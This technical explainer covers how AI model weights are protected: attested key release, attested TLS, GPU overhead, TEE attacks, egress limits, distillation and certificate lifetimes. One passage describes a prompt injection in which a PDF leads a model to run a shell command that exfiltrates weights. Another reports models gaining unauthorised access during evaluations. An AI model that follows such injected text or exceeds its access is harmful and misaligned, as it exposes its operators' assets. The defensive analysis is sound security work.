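The key-release authority has the most power, because anyone who controls it can approve a malicious image and send that image the data keys. NVIDIA's *Primary Roles* assigns this role to the model provider, which can hire someone else to do it. The buyer shouldn't hire the cloud provider, because administrators who ran the GPU host, the verifier and the key-management service could change the list of approved measurements and get the keys from their own system.

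NVIDIA's validated setup for confidential VMs uses two products from a separate company, Fortanix. One checks the evidence, and the other stores or wraps the model keys and releases them under the approved policy. Customers can use Fortanix's hosted service or run both products themselves.

Some companies run their models on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many machines. Its administrators can normally open a command shell in a running container, which would let them copy the weights. The Kubernetes version of NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* adds the workload image and the runtime policy to the evidence. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* specifies a policy that forbids remote login, command execution and root shells. If an administrator loosened that policy, the verifier would reject the machine.

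### Connecting the evidence to TLS

The harness can use the same evidence to check which software is running behind the model server's name. In attested TLS, the evidence also covers the key that the server uses in the handshake:

1. The inference server generates a TLS key pair inside the confidential VM and never exports the private key.
2. The harness sends a nonce.
3. The VM obtains a signed report that includes Hash(nonce ‖ TLS public key).
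4. The harness, or a verifier it trusts, checks the report and compares the measurements with the approved ones.
5. The harness checks that the hash matches the public key in the server's certificate.
6. The server's signature in the TLS handshake proves that it has the private key.

If all of this succeeds, the encrypted connection ends inside a VM running approved software. The fifth check is easy to leave out, but without it the cloud provider could answer the harness from its own server, forward genuine evidence from the confidential VM, and pass every other check.

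A leaked TLS private key would allow a similar attack, since the thief could hold the connection and forward fresh evidence from the real VM. Including a value derived from the connection's shared secret in the evidence ties it to that connection, so forwarded evidence would not match. A simpler design puts the evidence in the certificate, but then the client cannot supply a nonce, and the evidence is as old as the certificate.

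Another approach leaves the check to a certificate authority (CA). In the setup with Fortanix, the VM gets its certificate only after it passes attestation. The harness can then use ordinary TLS software and trust that CA. But the harness depends on the CA's check being correct, and it cannot detect a change that happened after the certificate was issued.

Evidence about the software doesn't necessarily identify the model, because the weights may arrive as separate files after the VM has started and so may not be included in the boot measurements. The buyer can put the digest of the approved weights in the measured settings and have the startup program reject any weights that don't match it. An engineer would then have to change the settings to load a new model, and the measurements would no longer match.

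The payments agent doesn't benefit directly, because it connects to the harness on the buyer's server and never to the GPU host. For the agent to rely on a model digest that the buyer sends with a payment request, the harness would have to run in a confidential VM too and check the model server's evidence.

NVIDIA's key-release process follows RATS, the IETF's general architecture for attestation. The formats for specific hardware are less settled. *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal, 2026) proposes a common format for the result of checking an Intel TDX VM together with NVIDIA GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud. It is an individual draft from May 2026 and expires on 22 November. A separate IETF working group, Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT), is working on how to carry evidence in TLS. Until it finishes a standard, two companies that want attested TLS have to agree on a format themselves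 or use the same vendor's software.

### Performance costs on current GPUs

NVIDIA advertises that confidential computing runs at up to 98% of normal performance. Tinfoil, an independent company, has measured overhead from about 1% to over 100%, depending mainly on the software that runs the model. Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil, which sells confidential inference and bears this overhead itself.

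Both used Intel TDX and compared the same workload with the confidential modes on and off:

| Source | GPUs | Workload | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300 | Qwen 3.5 397B on SGLang, 4 to 256 simultaneous requests | 1.0–7.5% lower throughput |
| Verma and Drean | B300 | Inference with engines adapted to confidential mode | As little as 1% more time per token |
| Verma and Drean | B300 and H200 | Inference with unadapted vLLM | About 30% more time per token under heavy load, over 100% under light load |
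| Verma and Drean | 8 × H200 | Training Gemma 4 31B | 18.0% lower throughput (all weights), 32.3% (LoRA) |
| Verma and Drean | 8 × B300 | Training Llama 3.3 70B | 21.0% lower throughput (all weights), 29.7% (LoRA) |

SGLang, vLLM and TRT-LLM are inference engines, programs that run a model and schedule its requests. LoRA trains a small set of added weights, which takes fewer computing resources than training the whole model. For inference, Verma and Drean ran Gemma 4 31B on one B300 GPU and Kimi K2.6 on eight.

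Most of NVIDIA's results are worse than its headline claim, with only two of its 14 configurations losing 2% or less. NVIDIA also recorded how long users waited for the first token, but its table doesn't include those times. Most of Tinfoil's figures come from a single run in each mode, so chance could explain a 1% difference but not a doubling.

In confidential mode, calculations inside the GPU run at full speed, but communication between the CPU and the GPU is slower, so the delay depends on how many commands the software sends. The CPU may send the GPU hundreds or thousands of commands to produce one token. On a B300, Verma and Drean measured 7.4 microseconds per command normally and 26 in confidential mode. A thousand separate commands would therefore add almost 19 milliseconds to every token. Most engines avoid this by recording a sequence of commands once and replaying it with a single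 command.

The GPU also has to return each finished token to the CPU. Normally, the engine's scheduler prepares the next step during the copy. In confidential mode, the copy can make the scheduler wait, leaving the GPU idle. The adapted versions of SGLang and TRT-LLM run the copy on a separate thread so that the scheduler can continue. Verma and Drean point out that such changes weaken the promise that customers can move any model into confidential mode without modifying their software.

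An unadapted engine causes the greatest slowdown under light loads, such as an invoice agent that handles one email at a time. If the model normally takes 5 seconds to write an answer, it might take more than 10. The buyer can probably avoid most of that delay by changing engines, and an accounts department might not mind the rest.

Confidential mode also slows down loading the weights. The usual fast method of copying data to a B300 dropped from 55.7 GB per second to between 4 and 11, while the ordinary method dropped only from 19.2 to 15.0. Copying one terabyte over one connection therefore takes about 18 seconds without confidential mode. With it, the copy takes 67 seconds by the ordinary method, or up to 250 seconds if the engine keeps using the formerly fast one. This delay occurs only when the model starts.

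### Use by model developers and clouds

Developers have the strongest reason to use this method when their weights leave their own data centres. In a post on NVIDIA's blog, for example, Google Cloud's Sachin Gupta describes bringing Google's Gemini models to customers' premises on Blackwell GPUs with confidential computing. According to the post, this protects customers' prompts from being read and the model from unauthorised access or tampering.

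Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes how a model owner could serve a model in a trusted execution environment, but it is a design paper, not evidence that Anthropic runs Claude this way. NVIDIA reports that Dell and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, use its technology to protect proprietary weights on customers' premises. It also says its GPUs will help expand Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs Apple Intelligence on servers. Both accounts come from the supplier.

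Cloud customers can already check some of the hardware themselves. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes a tool that collects attestation evidence from a GPU with a nonce the customer chooses, and Kostal's draft covers the equivalent setup in Azure.

NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal on 21 October 2026. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) describes it as a way for developers of frontier models to use dedicated servers in other companies' data centres. The model owner operates and verifies the whole machine, so there is no provider's hypervisor to guard against. This suits a laboratory that uses entire servers better than a buyer running one invoice agent.

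CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, announced a similar plan the same month. Its customers can keep their encryption keys in their own systems and require attestation before releasing them. CoreWeave does not yet protect weights in use, but it plans to do so on NVIDIA's newer Rubin GPUs, starting with selected bare-metal machines. Until then, decrypted weights may be unprotected even if the customer controls the keys.

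## What encryption of weights does not prevent

Even with attested key release, the approved machine has to hold the weights in readable form to run the model. NVIDIA lists threats its design does not cover, including flaws in the inference code, a compromised key-release administrator and physical attack. A competitor can also copy much of a model's behaviour by sending it questions, without obtaining the weights.

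### Flaws in approved software

Attestation shows that the GPU host is running the software the buyer approved, not that the software is free of bugs. Suppose the inference server has a bug that makes it include parts of its memory in some replies. The measurements still match, so the key broker releases the data keys. An intruder who can send requests to the server can then collect the weights piece by piece.

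The best protection is to run as little software as possible next to the weights. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which is meant to defend frontier models against the most capable states, puts every system that reads the weights in a "weight enclave". This is an isolated network where only tested and signed code may run. Signed code can still have bugs, but an intruder who exploits one cannot easily bring in other tools.

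Thiergart and colleagues also point out that current AI chips have no mechanism to stop an intruder from combining permitted operations to move data out. One possible remedy is Ascend-CC, a research design in which the chip's firmware verifies the sequence of tasks. Another is to allow only GPU programs that have been verified not to leak data, alone or in combination.

After fixing a bug, the buyer has to remove the old image's measurement from the approved list. Otherwise, someone who controls the GPU host could start the buggy version, which would still pass attestation and receive the data keys.

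### Staff who can change the approved list

An engineer who controls the list of approved images can reach the decrypted weights without exploiting a bug. They can approve an image that allows remote login and start it on the GPU host, and every log entry will show a successful check.

The usual control requires two people for each change. In the invoice system, one engineer could propose new measurements and a second, from another team, could approve them with a separate key. The key-management service should enforce this rule, because an administrator could bypass a rule that exists only in a written procedure. Anthropic reports that it requires two-party authorization for access to model weights.

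Two approvals don't help if both people approve a hash from a compromised build system. The LiteLLM attack showed that release systems are attractive targets. The buyer can build the image on two independent systems and compare the hashes, if the build always produces identical output from the same source code.

Some staff can also access the weights before the build system encrypts them. The training machines, the researchers' test copies and any backups need the same two-person rule, or a dishonest employee could copy the weights from there.

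### Published attacks on TEEs

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that requires physical access to install a device on the machine. SC Media reports that the device uses cheap, off-the-shelf electronics. The researchers extracted cryptographic keys from the two main technologies for confidential VMs, Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. NVIDIA's confidential GPUs rely on these VMs, so the attack also broke GPU attestation.

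SecurityWeek reports that TEE.fail works on DDR5 memory, which the latest TEE products use. WireTap and Battering RAM, two other physical attacks published in 2025, worked only on machines with the older DDR4 memory.

Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks are outside the threat models of these products. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD has no plans to provide mitigations and that there was no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail in a real attack. The researchers recommend software countermeasures but expect them to be expensive. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that fixing the underlying weakness requires changes to the processor hardware.

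*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes BadFuse, an attack that needs no physical access and affects AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors, sold as EPYC Milan. An attacker who can run code in outdated firmware on the chip's security processor obtains a root secret behind the chip's attestation keys. A machine could then prove that its firmware is up to date and still be insecure.

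An attacker with a stolen attestation key could forge evidence for an unprotected machine. The buyer's verifier would accept it, and the key broker would send the data keys to a machine where the attacker can read everything. A key from any processor the verifier accepts might be enough, so the attacker wouldn't need to break into the buyer's own GPU host.

The buyer can reduce this risk by accepting evidence only from the specific processors it rents and by refusing Milan chips. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations vouch for their own machines, so that a verifier can reject a genuine chip in an unknown location. The paper also notes that guarded data centres resist physical attacks better, because someone has to install the device. Both measures work against outsiders but are weaker against the cloud provider's own employees, whom confidential computing was supposed to exclude.

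Thiergart and colleagues want stronger protection in the chips themselves, including sensors that detect tampering and can trigger erasure of sensitive data. Chip makers need years to add such features, so the draft advises companies to approach them during hardware design.

### Limits on outgoing data

All of these routes require the thief to get the weights out of the data centre, which is where their size helps the defender. If only 10 GB leaves, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB over the network, whatever bug or password they used. The shortest time a theft can take is:

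time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes / limit in bits per second

At 1 gigabit per second, one terabyte takes 8,000 seconds. The thief can shorten this by compressing the weights, perhaps at some cost in quality. The last column shows the time if compression reduces them to a quarter of their size:

| Limit on outgoing data | 1 TB of weights | Compressed to 250 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
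| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 2.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days |

A long delay helps only if someone notices the theft in the meantime, so the buyer also needs monitoring and a way to cut the connection.

A strict limit on model output is easy to set for the invoice agent. If it handles 200 invoices a day and calls the model five times for each, with 4 KB of text in each reply, it receives 4 MB a day. With a limit of 10 MB a day, stealing one terabyte would take about 274 years, or about 68 years for the compressed copy.

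Limiting outbound traffic is harder for a company that serves the public, because its customers' answers leave by the same route that stolen weights would. If a million people each receive 50 tokens per second, at about 4 bytes per token, the company sends out 200 MB of legitimate answers per second, or one terabyte every 83 minutes. A limit low enough to make theft impractical would cut off the customers. A thief who could hide data in just 1% of that traffic could take a terabyte in less than six days.

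There are several ways to lower the limit without losing customers:

- Compression of the answers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that ordinary language compresses much better than weights usually do. If a program inside the data centre shrinks answers to a tenth of their size, the limit can be ten times lower.
- Less output. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves, or sending only aggregated results. Systems that exchange a lot of data with the model can move inside the enclave.
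- Checks on the answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) aims to detect replies that the model would not have produced, since a thief might be hiding data in them. Its goal is to increase the time for a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) also considers making the weights harder to compress and limiting transfers between machines inside the data centre. The transfer limits would stop a thief from quickly gathering the weights on a machine with a faster connection to the outside.

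In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had deployed "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" on data leaving its secure environment. These controls detect unusual bandwidth use so that security systems can block suspicious traffic. Anthropic expected the bandwidth limits to become low enough over time that stealing the weights before being detected would be very difficult. It added that the work had forced its engineers to learn how data flows out of their systems.

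Anthropic enforces these limits in the network, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary on AI companies' security. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires hardware to enforce them, so that they hold even if an intruder takes over the surrounding software. The draft also assumes the weights are much larger than the legitimate output, and requires other controls where they are not.

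The buyer should not rely on the GPU host to enforce the limit, because an intruder on the host could turn it off. The cloud provider can instead enforce it on separate network equipment. This protects against a bug in the inference server, but a dishonest provider could remove the limit.

### Keeping tools away from the weights

The weights are easier to reach if an agent's tools run next to the model. Suppose an engineer moves the harness and its tools from the buyer's server into the confidential VM on the GPU host to save money and avoid network delay. The VM's new measurements go through the normal approval process, so attestation succeeds.

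If a supplier's PDF contains hidden instructions, the model may follow them and call a shell tool to run a command. If the tool has enough permissions, the command can read the decrypted weights and send them to the attacker's server. A confidential VM doesn't protect the weights from a program running inside it.

The process that runs tools should therefore share neither host, network nor credentials with the machine that holds decrypted weights:

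| If they share | What an injected command might do | Separation in the invoice system |
|---|---|---|
| The host | Read the weights from disk or memory | Tools run on the buyer's server, and the model runs on the GPU host |
| The network | Attack the model server or the key broker directly | The GPU host accepts model requests only from the harness, and the tool sandbox has no route to it |
| Credentials | Change the approved list or start a new image | The tools' accounts have no rights over the GPU host, the stored weights or the key-management service |

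The harness still needs one connection and one credential to query the model. An intruder who takes over the harness can use these to query it, but cannot read the weights without also finding a flaw in the inference server.

Credentials are the easiest of the three to overlook. The buyer might have a separate coding agent that maintains its cloud systems and can restart the GPU host. If that agent's account can also edit the approved measurements, a hidden instruction in a bug report could lead the agent to approve an attacker's image, which would then receive the data keys. A broker would not prevent this, so the account needs fewer rights.

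Thiergart and colleagues apply a similar separation to AI research by having models run experiments in confined environments outside the weight enclaves. Their draft also counts a model that tries to copy its own weights as a type of insider threat, but leaves specific defences to later versions.

Recent incidents show why one barrier is not enough. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were taking part in cybersecurity evaluations without their usual safeguards, and a configuration error in a third party's test environment had given them Internet access. The post doesn't describe a theft of weights, but if the models' tools had been running on a machine with decrypted weights, the same error would have left a path from the weights to the Internet.

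### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another. Developers commonly and legitimately use it to make smaller versions of their own models. A competitor that collects enough answers from someone else's model can also use it to copy that model's abilities.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of doing this to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

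| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities targeted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning and grading answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic attributes the campaigns to the three developers with "high confidence", based on network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. It has not published the underlying records, and it competes with all three. It also reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

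The resulting copy is a different model that imitates some of the original's abilities. Encrypting the weights doesn't prevent this, because the imitator never gets them. Limiting outgoing data doesn't help much. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 4 KB of text, the total would be 64 GB, a small fraction of what a large service sends out, and all of it would look like ordinary answers.

Developers instead have to look for unusual patterns across accounts. A single request to analyse data is normal, but tens of thousands of similar ones from coordinated accounts suggest that someone is collecting training material. Anthropic uses classifiers to detect such patterns, shares information with other companies and has tightened its checks on the types of accounts that fraudsters used most. It is also developing ways to make answers less useful for training a copy without making them worse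 for customers.

These checks are difficult because the accounts are easy to replace. One reseller managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. The problem continued after February, and Anthropic (2026) mentions in its September threat report an illicit distillation case involving a model from its most capable classes, Fable and Mythos.

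The invoice agent's model has no public interface, so an imitator would first need access to the harness or the credential for the model server. The buyer can limit the credential's daily requests and investigate any sudden increase. It should also give contractors their own credentials. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used Anthropic's Mythos Preview without permission. They didn't need the weights to do this, and they took none. The access path stayed open for several weeks.

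### RAND's security levels and what developers have reached

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organisation RAND identified 38 ways to attack model weights and defined five security levels (SL). Developers and critics still use these levels to compare companies:

| Level | Attackers that the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts with moderate effort |
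| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-level attackers in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable state-level attackers in most of their top-priority operations |

The wording for SL5 is more cautious than for the other levels. A company only needs a plausible claim that its system would stop these attackers.

Public estimates, which are not audits, put the leading developers around SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* calls their security "broadly equivalent" to that level and points to several lapses at Anthropic in 2026, including the contractors' use of Mythos Preview. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4, but stressed that companies don't state this publicly. A later RAND report on protecting research ideas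 instead of weights says only that most frontier developers might already be taking the measures for the lower levels.

Anthropic applied its own ASL-3 standard to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, with more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. The standard also covers corporate espionage but excludes sophisticated insiders. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that corporate espionage must include attacks by teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Such teams would be hard to stop because a cloud company's staff can have physical access to the machines that run Claude. The argument is about whether Anthropic could stop such a team, and is not evidence that one has tried.

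OpenAI's policy requires extra security during development for models that reach its highest risk category, "Critical", even if the company never releases them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* supports the principle but says the details are vague or missing.

Anthropic's published plans now go beyond ASL-3. In May 2026, the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By 19 October, it had built prototype isolated environments to measure how much they slow work, and it planned to run some models in isolation "in the near future". The prototypes did not focus on physical security. Anthropic has since added goals for the physical security of data centres because it is building more of its own. It aims to complete most of a longer list of improvements by July 2027, but says it cannot guarantee a specific level of protection against future attackers.

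Anthropic's *Previous goals* lists a study of confidential computing for all of model development as a candidate project in February 2026. By April the company had chosen two others, the isolated environments and a method for checking that an answer came from a particular set of weights. This method is mainly a defence against someone secretly changing a model, though it might also reveal data hidden in answers. Anthropic says the prototype runs on its production systems.

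SL5 is further away, and the task force behind the draft standard, which includes security engineers from frontier developers, wants companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. SL5 is meant to protect against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs do not yet meet the draft's requirements, because their memory isolation depends on the CPU's trusted environment and their threat model excludes physical attack. The first version of the standard therefore concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff vetting, which a company has to start on years before it needs them.

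## How long an agent's certificate should last

A thief can use a stolen private key only until its certificate expires, whereas stolen model weights remain usable indefinitely. The buyer runs the CA that certifies the invoice agent, so it chooses the expiry date. An earlier date gives a thief less time, but it also means the agent depends on the CA for more frequent replacements. If a replacement doesn't arrive before the current certificate expires, the agent can no longer request payments.

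### Certificates, renewals, tokens and sessions

Engineers sometimes use "lifetime" for any of four periods:

| Period | What it measures | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate lifetime | From the start date to the end date in the certificate | 60 minutes |
| Renewal interval | From one new certificate to the next | 30 minutes |
| Token lifetime | From the issue of an access token to its expiry | 10 minutes |
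| Session length | From a full handshake until the last connection that relies on it closes | No limit unless someone sets one |

With these settings, the invoice agent receives a certificate that is valid from 9:00 to 10:00, and its replacement arrives at 9:30. The harness discards the first private key at 9:30, but a stolen copy would work until 10:00. The half-hour overlap gives the buyer time to repair the CA if the 9:30 renewal fails.

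Tokens have their own lifetimes, separate from the certificate's, because they carry permissions. If Maria leaves the finance department at 9:05, a ten-minute token issued at 9:00 still allows payments in her name until 9:10, regardless of when the certificate expires.

### Connections that outlive the certificate

The payments agent checks the invoice agent's certificate during the handshake, and TLS doesn't require another check while the connection stays open. Suppose the certificate expires at 10:00. A thief copies the private key at 9:20, before the harness replaces the key, and connects at 9:59. If the thief sends a small request every minute to keep the connection from timing out, the payments agent may still be accepting the thief's requests at 17:00.

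A TLS 1.3 key update lets either side switch to new encryption keys on an open connection, but it involves no certificate. TLS computes the new keys from the old ones, so a thief who has copied the connection's secrets can compute them too. Rosomakho (2025), in *Securing The Long Haul*, warns that a single snapshot of a program's memory is enough to steal such keys, and that neither side can detect the theft.

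The other feature is post-handshake authentication, in which the server asks for the client's certificate again. According to Rescorla, the client must have offered this when it connected, and it may still answer with an empty certificate message. HTTP/2 and QUIC carry much of today's web traffic and forbid the feature, so many agents cannot use it.

The IETF's *Certificate Update in TLS 1.3*, a draft from June 2026, would let either side send a new certificate over an open connection, so renewals wouldn't interrupt long-lived connections. A thief could stay connected by not sending one, so the server would still need a rule for clients that don't update.

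That rule can be a timer at the payments company:

1. During the handshake, the server notes the earliest end date among the client's certificate and the CA certificates above it.
2. It sets the connection to close at that time, or after a fixed maximum such as one hour if that comes first.
3. When the time comes, the server finishes the request in progress, accepts no more and closes the connection.
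4. The client has to complete a full handshake with a current certificate to continue.

The harness can avoid interruptions by opening a new connection whenever it receives a new certificate and letting the old connection finish. With one renewal every half hour, the extra handshake adds negligible overhead. But only the payments company can enforce the timer against a thief, so the buyer should ask it to do so when the two companies arrange to connect their systems.

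Resumed connections need the same limit. Each one can give the client a new ticket, so a client can keep resuming from one old handshake even though each ticket lasts at most seven days. The server should apply the original deadline to every new ticket.

Developers can't assume that their TLS library does this correctly. When resuming a session, Go's TLS library, *crypto/tls*, used to check only whether the client's own certificate had expired and ignored the CA certificates above it. Since a fix in early 2026, it starts a new handshake if none of the chains it verified earlier is still valid. Go's developers also found that copying a server's settings copied the keys that protect its session tickets, so a client could resume a session at a second server with quite different rules about whom to trust.

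### The trade-off in three formulas

Let *L* be the certificate lifetime and *r* the fraction of it after which the agent renews. For *N* agents:

average time a stolen key stays usable = *L*(1 − *r*/2)

CA outage that every agent survives = *L*(1 − *r*)

certificates per unit of time = *N*/(*rL*)

The first formula gives the average life left in a certificate when it is stolen. The agent replaces each certificate at age *rL*, so its age at a random moment is between 0 and *rL*, or *rL*/2 on average, which leaves *L* − *rL*/2. The second formula covers the worst case, an outage that begins just before a renewal, when the certificate has *L* − *rL* left. The third holds because each agent needs one certificate every *rL*.

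These results hold if every renewal creates a new key pair, the thief copies only the current key, and nobody revokes the certificate. The payments agent must also have an accurate clock and close connections when certificates expire. If it leaves them open, the longest possible session has to be added to the first result. The theft must happen at a random moment, because malicious software that runs when a new machine starts would get a fresh key with almost all of *L* left. Renewals must succeed on time and be spread evenly.

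For a large company with 10,000 agents that renew halfway through the lifetime (*r* = 1/2), the formulas give:

| Certificate lifetime | Average time a stolen key stays usable | CA outage every agent survives | Certificates the CA must issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3 min 45 s | 2 min 30 s | 67 per second |
| 1 hour | 45 minutes | 30 minutes | 5.6 per second |
| 24 hours | 18 hours | 12 hours | 14 per minute |
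| 47 days | 35 days | 23.5 days | 18 per hour |

The first two results differ by *rL*/2, so a stolen key always stays usable for longer, on average, than the outage the agents are sure to survive. If a company relies on certificates alone to get through a 12-hour outage, a thief will have more than 12 hours, on average, to use a stolen key. The company can narrow this gap only by renewing more often. With one-hour certificates renewed after 20 minutes, a stolen key stays usable for 50 minutes on average, the agents are sure to survive a 40-minute outage, and the CA has to issue 8.3 certificates per second.

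Renewing certificates later shortens the time a stolen key stays usable, but leaves agents less time to renew if the certificate issuer goes down. If agents renew one-hour certificates after 54 minutes instead of 30, a stolen key stays usable for 33 minutes on average instead of 45, but a six-minute outage can stop some of them.

A longer outage stops agents gradually, because their certificates differ in age. If certificates last an hour and agents renew them after 30 minutes, the first agents fail 30 minutes into the outage, half have failed by 45 minutes, and all have failed by an hour.

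Issuing the certificates is rarely the bottleneck. According to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference*, a SPIRE server accepts up to 500 certificate requests per second from one IP address by default, far more than even five-minute certificates need. The default limit for proving which machine a node program runs on is much lower, at one attempt per second from each address. If 1,000 hosts restart together behind a load balancer that hides their addresses, the last one waits almost 17 minutes for its identity. Operators can configure the server to get the real addresses from the load balancer.

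Agents that start at the same time will also renew their certificates at the same time unless the renewal time varies. Istio, a service mesh (software that runs a proxy beside each service to handle mutual TLS), randomises it. The listed default for its *pilot-agent* is a variation of 1% of the certificate's lifetime in either direction, which moves the renewal of a 24-hour certificate by up to about 15 minutes. If 10,000 agents start at the same moment, their renewal requests are spread over almost half an hour, or about six per second.

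Very short-lived certificates can also fail when clocks disagree. If the payments company's clock is three minutes fast, the company will reject a five-minute certificate during the last half minute before each renewal. These failures are hard to diagnose because the next attempt usually works. A one-hour certificate has at least 30 minutes left whenever the agent uses it, so the same clock error won't cause a rejection.

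### When a shorter lifetime does not help

An intruder who stays inside the harness process gets every new key the harness receives. They keep their access until someone removes them and the last key they copied expires. If the buyer takes ten days to find the intruder, that access lasts about 10.75 days with 24-hour certificates and 10.03 days with one-hour certificates. The shorter lifetime saves only about 17 hours, so faster detection would be a better investment.

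The short lifetime does help once the intruder is gone. The buyer can rebuild the host and know that every key from before the repair will be useless within an hour. With a one-year certificate, the buyer would have to make sure every partner had stopped accepting the old certificate.

A thief as fast as the ARTEX agent, which took five minutes, would usually finish before a one-hour certificate expired. A five-minute certificate might stop that thief, but not reliably.

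The remaining life also determines whether revocation is worth the effort. If it takes time *T* to notice a theft, revoke the certificate and get the payments agent to reject it, and the certificate had time *R* left when the thief copied the key, then:

time saved by revocation = max(0, *R* − *T*)

With one-hour certificates renewed halfway through their lifetime, *R* is between 30 and 60 minutes. If the whole process takes more than an hour, revocation never saves any time. If it takes 45 minutes, revocation comes too late in half of all cases and saves less than four minutes on average. With a 47-day certificate and a two-day process, it saves about 33 days on average.

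Even with one-hour certificates, the buyer needs a way to stop new ones from being issued, and the payments company needs a way to block the agent's name. Both measures work against an intruder who keeps receiving new keys, while revoking a single certificate does not.

### Defaults in SPIRE, Istio, Linkerd and Let's Encrypt

Most companies will start with whatever their software does by default. Linkerd in the table below is another service mesh.

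| Issuer | Credential | Default lifetime | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIRE | Workload certificate | 1 hour | At half the lifetime |
| SPIRE | JWT-SVID (bearer token) | 5 minutes | Separate from certificate renewal |
| SPIRE | CA certificate | 24 hours | Automatic |
| Istio | Workload certificate | 24 hours | At about half the lifetime |
| Linkerd | Workload certificate | 24 hours | Automatic |
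| Linkerd | Issuer certificate and trust anchor (root CA certificate) | 1 year | Manual unless the company automates it |
| Let's Encrypt | Standard server certificate | 90 days, falling to 45 | By the customer's software |
| Let's Encrypt | Short-lived server certificate | 160 hours | By the customer's software |

By the formulas, moving from SPIRE's default to Istio's increases the average time a stolen key stays usable from 45 minutes to 18 hours, and the longest CA outage that all agents survive from 30 minutes to 12 hours. SPIRE's default suits a company that can restore its CA quickly, while Istio's suits one whose engineers may need a night to do so.

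SPIRE's bearer tokens last only five minutes, presumably because a thief can use a copied token without a private key. An administrator can set a different lifetime for each registration entry, so the invoice agent could have shorter certificates than a program that only reads public data. But a workload certificate stops working once the CA certificate above it expires, so a company that wants 47-day certificates from SPIRE must first extend the CA certificate's 24-hour lifetime.

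SPIRE also has a setting for companies that care more about outages. According to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference*, a company can specify how long its workloads should survive without the server, with a minimum of 24 hours. The node program then renews each certificate when that much of its lifetime remains. If the certificate doesn't last at least 12 hours longer than the chosen period, the node program goes back to renewing it halfway through its lifetime. The shortest lifetime that works with this setting is therefore 36 hours, with renewal after 12. A stolen key then stays usable for 30 hours on average, 40 times as long as under SPIRE's default.

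Let's Encrypt began offering its six-day certificates to everyone in January 2026. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, gives unreliable revocation as a main reason. When a site revokes a certificate, many clients never find out and remain exposed until it expires, which can take 90 days. The six-day certificates are opt-in, and Let's Encrypt has no plans to make them the default because not everyone has automated renewal.

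If a customer renews a six-day certificate at half its lifetime, its server can keep working through an 80-hour outage at Let's Encrypt. The payments company could use one for its server, but the invoice agent could not use one to identify itself. Helme notes in *Let's Encrypt to offer 6 day certificates* that six-day certificates do not allow client authentication.

### The schedule for public certificates

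Public CAs can't choose lifetimes freely. The CA/Browser Forum, whose members are CAs and browser makers, sets a maximum, and in April 2025 it voted to lower that maximum in three steps:

| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

Apple proposed the change. According to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), 25 CAs voted for it, none against, and five abstained. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla voted in favour. The Forum's first rules had allowed certificates to last 60 months.

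The main argument for shorter lifetimes is that a certificate describes the situation on the day the CA issued it. If the payments company sells its domain, it still has a valid certificate for a name that now belongs to someone else. A CA may also rely on an earlier check of who controls the domain, and the ballot eventually cuts the maximum age of such a check from 398 days to 10. Under the old rules, the information behind a certificate could be 796 days old by the time the certificate expired. From March 2029, the maximum is 57 days.

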